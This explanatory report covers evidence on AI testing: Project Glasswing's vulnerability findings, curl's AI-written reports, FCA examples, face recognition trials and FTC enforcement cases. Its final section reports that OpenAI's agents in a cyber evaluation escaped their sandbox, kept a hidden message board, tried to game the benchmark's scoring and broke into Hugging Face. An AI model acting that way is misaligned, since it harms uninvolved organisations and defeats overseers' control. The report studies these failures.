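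| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | Maintainers, as counted by Anthropic |

The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, and the project prioritises those that appear most serious. The other 83% could contain a much larger share of mistakes. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and others that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic acknowledges these limitations and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

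The models were less reliable at judging severity. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. A security team that patched in the order the model suggested would have wrongly prioritised 658 findings, most of them real but less urgent.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before details become public, some maintainers had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and the people who fix software were overloaded. The first reason is less convincing for the November figures, because the 1,596 reports made by 22 May were by then more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Unannounced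 patches probably explain part of the gap, and so do false reports, since nobody had checked 1,129 of the 1,596.

The backlog of reports without a known patch also grew between the two dates, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers received about 150 reports a week, and Anthropic learned of about 23 patches a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

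Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slowest cases and will rise as maintainers patch them.

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, and so set up a fake bank site that looked genuine to customers. The maintainers have patched wolfSSL, but devices running an old version remain at risk until they are updated.

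VulnCheck, an outside security company, checked parts of this account by analysing Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the project began. It calculated that maintainers had received 9.8% of the findings and fixed 0.8%. The 9.8% appears to include 245 findings that Anthropic later withdrew. VulnCheck used Anthropic's own records, so its analysis confirms how few flaws maintainers had fixed but not that the flaws were real.

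The security expert Bruce Schneier was more critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic has a sound reason for withholding details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Its ledger partly addresses the problem by showing a hash for each finding, which is a short code calculated from the details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match what it recorded earlier. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, and outsiders can examine only the findings already published.

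Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed, because open-source software has no list of planted flaws like the one in DARPA's competition. The maintainers of a program that Mythos has searched therefore can't conclude from the project's 94.2% figure that few flaws remain.

### Mozilla and curl

Companies that search their own code avoid part of the bottleneck, because the engineers who receive a finding can also repair it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Because Mozilla's engineers repaired the vulnerabilities, the figure is better evidence than a model's own count. But the two figures don't allow a fair comparison of the models, because the tests covered different versions of the browser and Mozilla may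 have spent more time on the later test.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs with the same model, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic, which reports this judgement, gives neither rate. Anthropic also reports that customers used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. On PatchBench, many patches stopped the crash without properly repairing the program, so the number of patches alone doesn't show how many of those vulnerabilities were properly fixed.

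The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, received many AI-written security reports that nobody had checked before submitting them. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports it received that year appeared to be worthless AI-generated text. About 5% of all reports had revealed a real vulnerability. Three or four people typically examined each report, and they had to take even implausible ones seriously in case they were true. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to submit bad ones.

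By then, AI had also helped produce some of curl's most useful reports. In September 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the project a long list of possible bugs he had found with AI-based code scanners. The developers made about 50 fixes as a result, mostly for ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team verified the findings in both cases, so a vendor's generous counting can't explain the difference. It probably came from the tools and the person using them. Rogers understood what the scanners reported, while many of the other senders had apparently copied a chatbot's answer without being able to judge it.

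If 5% of reports are real, the project's volunteers read 20 reports for each real vulnerability. At the 94.2% precision that Anthropic's reviewers found, they would read just over one. Maintainers who agree to receive unreviewed findings get them sooner but lose some protection from false reports.

### Untested customer services

In cyber defence, a maintainer may eventually confirm or reject a finding, but a customer who gets a confusing or wrong answer from a bank's chatbot may just give up, and the bank will not learn of the mistake unless it looks for it.

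On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in financial firms' use of AI, and updated the page on 1 December. The publication contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA drew on its supervision of firms, an online survey, discussions with industry and consumer bodies, and programmes in which firms test AI with its help.

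The Paypers (2026) reports that some firms overstated what their AI could do, and some launched automated customer journeys without enough testing. A customer journey is the steps a person goes through to, say, open an account or report a fraud. Even if each step has a low error rate, a large share of customers can still run into a mistake at some step, as with the many checks in an insurance claim.

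Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that some firms exaggerated how accurate or reliable their systems were, and that others assumed AI-written text was clear without testing it on customers. The FCA also warned against relying too heavily on language models to recognise vulnerable customers without suitable tests and safeguards. Overall accuracy is a poor test here, because a model that never recognised a bereaved or heavily indebted customer would still be right about everyone else.

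National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that one firm used AI to reword its replies to complaints and showed the new wording to a sample of consumers before using it. They found it clearer. This was the right way to test the wording, but it couldn't show whether the firm had decided the complaints correctly, and a clearer letter may make a wrong refusal more convincing. Another firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag people who might need a human adviser. To find out whether the list works, the firm would have to check some conversations that the chatbot didn't flag.

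The FCA also found that firms could rely too much on human review, which gave them a false sense of comfort while the model's problems remained. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) concludes from this that a firm whose staff keep correcting the same error should consider changing the model or how it uses it.

These examples come from the FCA, a regulator that can demand information from firms, which makes them more credible than companies' own success stories. But the FCA chose them to illustrate its advice, so they don't show how common each fault is. It is also unclear how many customers lost money or gave up because a firm hadn't tested its customer journey.

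### Audit firms that did not measure the effect

Auditors use automated tools to search a company's accounts for unusual transactions. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve and monitor such tools, some of which use AI. The firms had procedures for certifying a tool before staff could use it, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

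Certification can show that a tool works as its designers intended, for example that it flags every payment entered at a weekend, but not that auditors find more errors with it. Auditors might spend their time on harmless weekend payments, or look less carefully at the transactions the tool didn't flag.

A firm could study how the tools affect audit quality, because the FRC and the firms themselves inspect and grade a selection of audits every year. It could introduce a new tool in randomly chosen teams a year before the others, then compare the grades. Without random selection, the comparison could be misleading, because auditors may use more tools on large and complicated companies, where mistakes are also more likely. The FRC found that the largest firms had no systematic evidence of whether the tools raise audit quality, not that the tools lower it.

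### Face recognition in supermarkets

Some of the most detailed public figures on false alerts in a system that affects consumers come from New Zealand. In 2024 the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tested face recognition in 25 shops for about six months. The system compared each customer's face with a list of people the shop had recorded for earlier offences. When it found a likely match, trained staff checked it before deciding whether to act. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner monitored the trial and published his findings in June 2025.

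The system scanned 225,972,004 faces, including repeat scans of the same people. It raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them as matches. If the staff were right, precision was about 69%. Some of the other 534 alerts may also have been correct, since some people may have left before staff could compare the pictures.

A vendor could describe the same results far more favourably. Even if all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, they amounted to about two in every million scans, so the system raised no alert for more than 99.999% of the faces that weren't on the list. Both figures are accurate, but the 69% is more relevant to a shopper whom a guard is about to approach, because it applies to people the system has flagged.

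The system's settings could mislead staff in a similar way. At first it raised an alert when two faces scored at least 90% for similarity, and the company later increased the threshold to 92.5%. Someone who reads "90% match" as a 90% chance that the customer is the offender will be too confident, because the score measures how alike two pictures are. The chance also depends on how many innocent customers resemble someone on the list.

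Human checks did not prevent every mistake. In April 2024, a system alert drew the attention of staff at a supermarket in Rotorua to a woman, whom they took for a person banned from the shop. They told her to leave, although she offered to prove her identity. The company blamed human error. Staff made the final decision, but to get it right they had to notice that the system was mistaken, as did the analysts in Microsoft's trial who saw a wrong verdict on a phishing email.

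An evaluation also estimated that the system reduced serious harmful behaviour, such as assaults and threats, by 16%. Unlike most field evidence, this estimate was based on a comparison with shops that did not have the cameras. It may be too high if some offenders went to other supermarkets instead, particularly those in the comparison. The Commissioner concluded that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act, largely because of its safeguards, such as deleting nearly all images within a minute. A shop that used the same software without those safeguards might not comply.

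The evaluation didn't measure the system's sensitivity. If a banned person walked past the cameras in a cap and mask and nobody recognised him, he was counted as a harmless scan. To estimate the number of misses, the company could have asked volunteers to join the list and walk through the shops at busy times.

### Fraud and money laundering

Banks publish less about their systems, partly because criminals could use the information. Google Cloud announced in 2023 that its AI system for detecting money laundering had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity at HSBC, while the number of alerts fell by more than 60%.

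If both figures cover the same period and the same kind of customers, precision rose between five and ten times (2/0.4 = 5 and 4/0.4 = 10). If one alert in 20 had been worth reporting before, between a quarter and a half would be afterwards. That would greatly benefit investigators, as well as innocent customers whose accounts they would otherwise have examined. But the figures come from the seller, and there is no control group. "Confirmed" also means only that bank staff found the activity suspicious. The bank may never learn whether the customer had laundered money, so its staff could repeatedly confirm the same innocent pattern.

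Single successes are even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. But this example doesn't show how many genuine transfers the model flagged, how many frauds it missed, or whether the bank's existing checks would have stopped this transfer.

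Better figures may come from the FCA's AI Live Testing programme, in which firms try out AI systems with the regulator's support. According to the FCA (2026), the second group includes Barclays, Experian and UBS, and its projects range from payments made by AI agents to detecting money laundering. The regulator plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The firms applied and the FCA selected them, so they are probably more careful than average. Their results would be most useful if they included a random sample of the transactions that each system did not flag, checked by investigators who did not know the system's output.

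## Enforcement cases over untested or overstated systems

Companies rarely publish the contracts and internal presentations behind a failed system, but an authority can obtain them in an investigation. Many of the cases that reveal how little testing a company had done come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A company may be acting deceptively if it claims an accuracy it can't support. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

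The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, so a complaint contains allegations rather than findings. Most of the companies described here settled, usually without admitting or denying the allegations, and no court decided whether they were true. The most reliable parts of a complaint are quotations from the company's own contracts and records, which the company would find hard to dispute.

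### No test before use: Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting and other crimes. Cameras compared customers' faces with a list of at least tens of thousands of people, and the system alerted staff by phone when a match scored above a threshold. In a complaint filed in federal court on 19 December 2023, the FTC (2023) described failures at all five links between a test and a decision.

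According to the complaint, nobody at Rite Aid measured how often the system was right. The first vendor didn't claim any particular level of accuracy, and its contract disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Rite Aid didn't ask whether the vendor had tested the product. It then tried the system in a few shops without counting the false alerts. An internal presentation that recommended expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When Rite Aid changed vendors, it again asked for no test results.

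Rite Aid would have learned little from a vendor's test on clear photographs anyway, because its own pictures were so poor. The company's rules required even lighting, a neutral expression and a face turned to the camera, but staff added stills from security cameras, phone snapshots and photographs of images on a video monitor. One employee told the vendor that most images from the recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many crimes happened at night, when the cameras worked worst. Rite Aid had also trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

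Rite Aid couldn't reliably measure how often its alerts were right either. The first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second did, but between December 2019 and July 2020 staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts. They still recorded thousands of false matches, but nobody can calculate the system's precision from these records, because staff may have been more likely to report obvious mistakes or alerts they had acted on. Precision in the New Zealand supermarket trial, about 69%, could be calculated only because staff there checked the alerts and kept count.

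The company could have found many errors without help from staff. In those eight months the system raised more than 5,000 alerts in shops over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the list. More than 2,000 alerts matched a person whom the system had also recognised far away at almost the same time, which travel could not explain. One picture from a shop in the Bronx triggered over 1,000 alerts in about two and a half months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Deleting it would have removed nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that period. Checking a random sample of 300 alerts would have shown the system's precision to within about six percentage points.

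Staff who received the alerts knew even less than head office. The system calculated a confidence score for each match, but the alerts generally left it out, so a weak match looked the same as a strong one. Rite Aid's policy called for one or two hours of training, but the material hardly mentioned false matches, and the company almost never checked whether employees had received the training.

Most entries on the list told staff to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Staff were supposed to call out the suspect's name first, but most entries had no name. When an alert told employees only to observe a customer or offer service, they more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing them.

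Employees followed shoppers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of their families or colleagues. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the child was so upset. In another shop, staff called the police about a Black woman and asked her to leave. The system had wrongly matched her to a picture of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". A careful comparison would have exposed the error, which suggests that staff trusted the alert more than the picture.

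The FTC alleged that the harm fell most heavily on women and on Black, Asian and Latino shoppers. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. This evidence is indirect because Rite Aid had never tested whether its error rates differed by race or sex.

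Rite Aid settled but said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, Alder reports in *The HIPAA Journal*. The company said the programme was a pilot in a limited number of shops and that it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier. According to the complaint, a single entry on the list set off alerts in more than 130 shops within five days, which suggests the pilot was fairly large.

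### A test on the wrong texts: Workado

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. The company advertised it to marketers, students and other writers as 98.3% accurate, and for about a year offered unlimited use for $49 a month. When such a tool is wrong, a teacher may accuse an honest student of cheating, or an editor may unknowingly pay for an article that a chatbot wrote.

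The 98.3% came from a real test of a different task. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had taken a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and trained on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that its detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, and that it recognised text from several other AI programs. Workado never tested the detector on the kinds of text its customers submitted, but the students had, and their published results were available to Workado. On a mix of non-academic human and AI texts, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI texts.

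The FTC's press release later confused these figures. It gives 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general text, but in the complaint that is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI texts it caught. If the 53.2% sensitivity and the 74.5% overall accuracy come from the same test, and half of the texts were human, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts (0.5 × 0.532 + 0.5 × 0.958 = 0.745). It would then miss almost half of the AI texts but rarely label human texts as AI.

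Those accusations would still often be wrong. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. At these rates, the tool flags 53 of the AI essays and about 38 human-written ones, so about four in ten accused students are innocent. A teacher who believed the tool was right 98.3% of the time on both kinds of essay would expect 98 correct accusations and about 15 false ones.

### Claims that went beyond the evidence

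Evolv sells scanners that screen people for weapons at the doors of schools, hospitals and stadiums. It said its AI could detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. When the FTC took action in November 2024, the scanners were in more than 800 American schools. The complaint alleged that the scanners missed weapons and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student took a seven-inch knife through a scanner and stabbed another student with it.

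The school then made the scanner more sensitive, which doubled the rate of false alarms to 50%, according to Gizmodo's report on the court filing. That figure is almost certainly the share of people who set off a false alarm, not the share of alarms that were false, which would be close to 100% at any setting because hardly any students carry weapons. At a school with 1,000 students, staff would have about 500 bags to check each morning. The company could honestly have advertised a scanner that found more knives or one that rarely stopped anyone, but the complaint suggests that it couldn't offer both.

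A simpler problem was how the company described the machine. The complaint, quoted by the digital rights organisation EFF, alleged that the scanners detect only metal. Evolv insisted that its product was not a metal detector, which the FTC called "solely a marketing distinction". A buyer who understood what the sensor responds to would have expected trouble with metal water bottles and could have asked about it without any statistics.

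IntelliVision said that its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias". It had submitted its algorithms several times between 2019 and 2023 to NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes its results. According to the FTC, error rates in those results differed by sex and region of birth, and the software was not among the top performers. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and altered copies of those pictures, which add far less variety than new faces would.

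"Zero bias" could mean several things, for example that the designers had no prejudice or that false positives and false negatives are equally common in every group. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later the agency's chairman, argued that a company that doesn't specify which meaning it intends must have evidence for every reasonable one, including equal error rates. This is hard to do, because no finite test can prove that a difference is exactly zero. A seller can avoid this problem by instead publishing the measured error rates for each group, which would also be more informative to buyers.

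DoNotPay called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the service wrote legal documents or gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and that it hadn't hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. Techdirt quotes another allegation, that the technology had not been trained on a comprehensive and current collection of laws and court decisions. Without a test, DoNotPay had no basis for comparing its chatbot to a lawyer. Some of its letters may have been good, but neither the company nor its customers had a reliable way to tell which.

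### A rate that buyers could not interpret

Pieces Technologies sold a system that summarises patients' records for doctors and nurses, and at least four large Texas hospitals were using its products. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, referring to how often the system made serious invented statements. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024.

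A hospital couldn't have used the figure without knowing what the company had counted. If the rate applies to sentences and an average summary has 40 sentences, about one summary in 2,500 contains a severe error. If it applies to whole summaries, one in 100,000 does. The word "severe" adds uncertainty, because someone had to decide which invented details were serious. A wrong dose would surely count, but a wrong admission date might not, even if a nurse later relied on it to time a treatment.

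Supporting any version of the claim would also require a test of about 300,000 items with no severe errors, by the rule of three. A buyer could have asked how many items Pieces had checked and who had checked them.

### No test for unequal effects

In July 2025 Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell announced a settlement with Earnest, which refinances student loans, over its automated underwriting. One input to the company's model was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. Her office alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. A separate rule automatically refused applicants who didn't have at least a green card (permanent residence). Earnest denied breaking the law.

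Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because their former classmates had repaid differently. A paired audit would have missed this, as with the personal loans that Coots and colleagues audited. The lender would have to compare approvals and prices across groups to find the effect. It could then rerun the model without the college's default rate and see how much worse the model predicted repayment. If the predictions were almost as good, the lender would have little reason to keep an input that disadvantages one group.

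In a similar British case, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty when it tested live face recognition on crowds. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sexual bias, and the manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges did not find that the software was biased. A public authority in Britain can therefore break the law by failing to check for bias, and a supplier's trade secrets do not excuse that failure. The duty applies to public bodies, so it would cover an authority's own use of AI but not that of most supermarkets.

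### What the companies had to do

The settlements mostly restrict what the companies may say or do in future.

| Company | Authority | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | FTC | No face recognition for five years; delete the images and any models built from them; set up a monitoring programme before using such a system again |
| Workado | FTC | No claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence; keep the test records; email subscribers about the case |
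| Evolv | FTC | No unsupported claims about performance; let certain schools cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision | FTC | No misrepresentations about accuracy or bias |
| DoNotPay | FTC | Pay $193,000; no claims to replace a lawyer without evidence; notify past subscribers |
| Pieces | Texas | Explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them |
| Earnest | Massachusetts | Pay $2.5 million; test its models for unfair effects |

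Rite Aid's terms, summarised by Inside Privacy, go furthest because they stop the decisions themselves. Deleting the models as well as the pictures matters because a company could otherwise keep benefiting from data it shouldn't have used.

The Workado order is the most useful to anyone who wants to know what a sound accuracy claim requires. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, tells the company to keep several kinds of records for any test it relies on:

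- the test data and where they came from
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the data suit the way customers will use the product
- the statistical analysis, including tables of right and wrong answers for each category

The third item would have exposed the original mistake, because nobody could have justified testing a detector of AI-written advertisements on research abstracts. The last item would have revealed the 53.2% result, which could not be seen from a single accuracy figure.

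The order doesn't require anyone outside the company to repeat the test. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, supported the case but wanted Workado to submit its detector for independent testing, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy made a similar request. The FTC replied that its terms were enough because they already require objective tests by qualified people. Independent testing would have added cost for a small company. Workado's original figure had also come from an outside test by people with no stake in its sales, but the company misused it, so buyers needed someone to check whether the advertisement matched the test.

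The Evolv settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the order that a court approved on 5 December 2024, covers schools that signed up between April 2022 and June 2023. It excludes those that first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, bought 15 or more, or added more of them more than 45 days after first using them, apparently because these buyers knew what they were getting. That is fair for false alarms, which a school would notice on the first morning. But if no student brought a weapon during a 30-day trial, the school would have learned nothing about the knives the scanner misses.

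Holyoak (2024), another FTC commissioner, supported the complaint against Evolv but opposed the right to cancel. Without that right, the settlement would mainly have helped future customers, because its other terms leave a school with a scanner it may not want. None of the FTC's settlements over overstated accuracy requires payment to a third party, such as a wrongly accused student, and Workado's order requires no payment to anyone.

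### Insurers' claim algorithms in court

Disputes over insurance claims have gone to court more often, usually because customers sued. In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used it to cut off payments against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the program only guides staff and doesn't decide coverage.

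The lawsuit alleges an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed won about nine times out of ten. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If the insurer refused 100,000 claims, about 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. The appeals wouldn't show whether the other 99,800 refusals were right, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%. People probably appeal when their case is strong, which would make 90% too high, but many patients with good cases may be too ill to appeal. An insurer could estimate the true rate by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals.

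In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, including one for breach of contract. The insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The case can therefore depend on who made them, and the court may never have to determine how accurate nH Predict was.

Homeowners in Illinois have sued State Farm, alleging that its automated fraud screening subjected Black customers to more paperwork and longer delays. The insurer holds the data that could confirm or refute this, so the plaintiffs relied on a survey of about 800 customers. A survey can show that Black customers faced more questions, but it can't easily separate the effect of an algorithm from that of the staff who handled the claims. In 2023 a judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

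A February 2025 ruling by the European Union's top court made it easier for customers to obtain information about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. Such an explanation may reveal a wrong address or a missing payment in one person's file, but it won't reveal the system's error rate, which requires data on many customers.

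Australian courts and regulators have so far treated face recognition mainly as a privacy issue. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner ruled that the hardware chain Bunnings had unlawfully collected images of customers' faces to look for known offenders. A tribunal partly overturned that ruling in February 2026. It accepted that Bunnings could use the technology for the limited purpose of fighting serious crime in its shops, but found that the company hadn't told customers enough about it. A shop can comply with such a ruling and still stop the wrong person if the system misidentifies a customer.

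### Which failures an authority notices

These cases don't show how common such failures are, because each became public after something went wrong and an authority or a lawyer noticed. Two lenders might use equally untested models, but the one whose customers complain is more likely to be investigated. The number of cases would also rise if an authority hired more investigators, even if companies were testing more carefully.

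Some failures are much easier to notice than others. Workado advertised its figure on a public website, where anyone could compare it with the students' published results. A stabbing drew attention to Evolv's scanner. Rite Aid told employees not to reveal that it used face recognition, but shoppers whom staff accused in public still knew that something had happened to them. A rejected loan applicant, however, seldom knows whether a better model would have approved her. None of these cases concerns a security product that closed a real alert, although that mistake could cost a company far more than $193,000.

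Wins and settlements also give a one-sided picture of the companies. A firm may settle because fighting the lawsuit would cost more, whether or not the allegations are true, and authorities tend to pursue cases they expect to win. The record is most useful as a list of ways testing can fail, with enough detail for other companies to check whether they are making the same mistakes.

### Acting before anyone is harmed

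The FTC has changed its position on its case against Rytr, and the change affects how early it will step in. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could write customer reviews, among other things. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool produced detailed reviews regardless of their accuracy, that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them, and that the feature had little or no legitimate use. It argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive and that the service was unfair in itself. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature, and a majority of commissioners approved the order in December 2024 over the objections of Ferguson and Holyoak.

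A year later the FTC cancelled its consent order against Rytr. Inside Privacy describes this as the agency's first step to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required the agency to review past orders that burden innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that only two of the commission's five seats were filled by then, both by Republicans.

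In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC reasoned that the original complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of customers who meant to. It also reasoned that a customer could use the tool honestly, to draft a review of something he had bought and then correct it. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the complaint's theory would also condemn makers of pencils and printers, since some people use those to produce false advertisements.

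The pencil comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument. A pencil maker can't see what its customers write, but Rytr had records of how many reviews each user had generated, and someone who generates thousands is unlikely to have tried thousands of products. Still, the missing evidence was a weakness in the FTC's case. The FTC could have searched shopping sites for the generated texts before banning the feature, or it could have ordered Rytr to limit the number of reviews per user instead.

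The argument for acting early is that harm is hard to prove afterwards. Someone who buys a bad vacuum cleaner because of a false review can't tell who wrote the review. If a company doesn't record its mistakes, as the FTC alleged of Rite Aid, waiting for proof gives it a reason not to start. The argument against is that an authority acting on a guess may remove a useful product, and customers will never learn what they lost. Small companies may also accept a ban because they can't afford to contest it.

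*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, concludes that the FTC will now require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. That goes slightly beyond the order, which also criticises the complaint for failing to show that harm was *likely*. The statute still allows the agency to act on likely harm. A test that reveals a high rate of false accusations could provide evidence of likely harm before anyone is accused.

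Cases about false accuracy claims are easier to defend. The commissioners voted 5–0 to act against Evolv, and the FTC completed the Workado case under Ferguson, after the AI Action Plan came out. The order that released Rytr cites DoNotPay as an example of a company the agency rightly held to account. In such cases, the FTC has to show only that the company lacked evidence for a claim that mattered to customers.

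It is harder for the FTC to act against a company that makes no claims about its system. Rite Aid's first vendor promised nothing about accuracy, and Rite Aid told shoppers nothing, so the FTC had to treat the face recognition as an unfair practice. It could cite searches, false accusations and calls to the police. If the FTC had examined the same system during the pilot, before those complaints came in, it would have found that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy or recorded its errors. Under the reasoning in the Rytr order, that might not have been enough to support a case.

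## Incident reports from 2026

Rite Aid's untested system harmed shoppers after the company deployed it. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed harm that occurred during cyber evaluations, when the models being tested broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. In the same year, the results of other cyber evaluations preceded a warning to British financial firms and led OpenAI to restrict access to one of its models.

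### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. The agents could install software from an internal server but were supposed to have no other connection to the outside. OpenAI also ran the models without some of the safeguards its public products have, to measure the most the models could do.

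The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the internal server and used it to reach the internet. They also used the server to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent took part.

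Faulty test questions helped cause the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some were impossible because the flaw in question could not be exploited. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

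The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the benchmark's paper online and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how agents obtained the flags, so the break-in couldn't have raised any agent's score.

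ExploitGym would therefore have been a poor guide to what these models could do. If the scoring program had accepted copied flags for all 198 unsolved tasks, a model's score would have risen by 22 percentage points without any gain in skill. Yet an agent got no points for breaking into a real company, which is the ability that worries defenders most.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal data sets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models and data that its users download. OpenAI later found that its agents had also used four accounts on other online services. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data.

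Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that triages its security alerts. The company disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI linked the alert to the intrusion the next day and announced the link on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

OpenAI could have discovered the problem in May. An agent left the first message on the server on 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. When the server failed in early July, the managers who dealt with it didn't know how significant the team's findings were. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the cyber evaluations. The rebuild hadn't fixed the underlying problem, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.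 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

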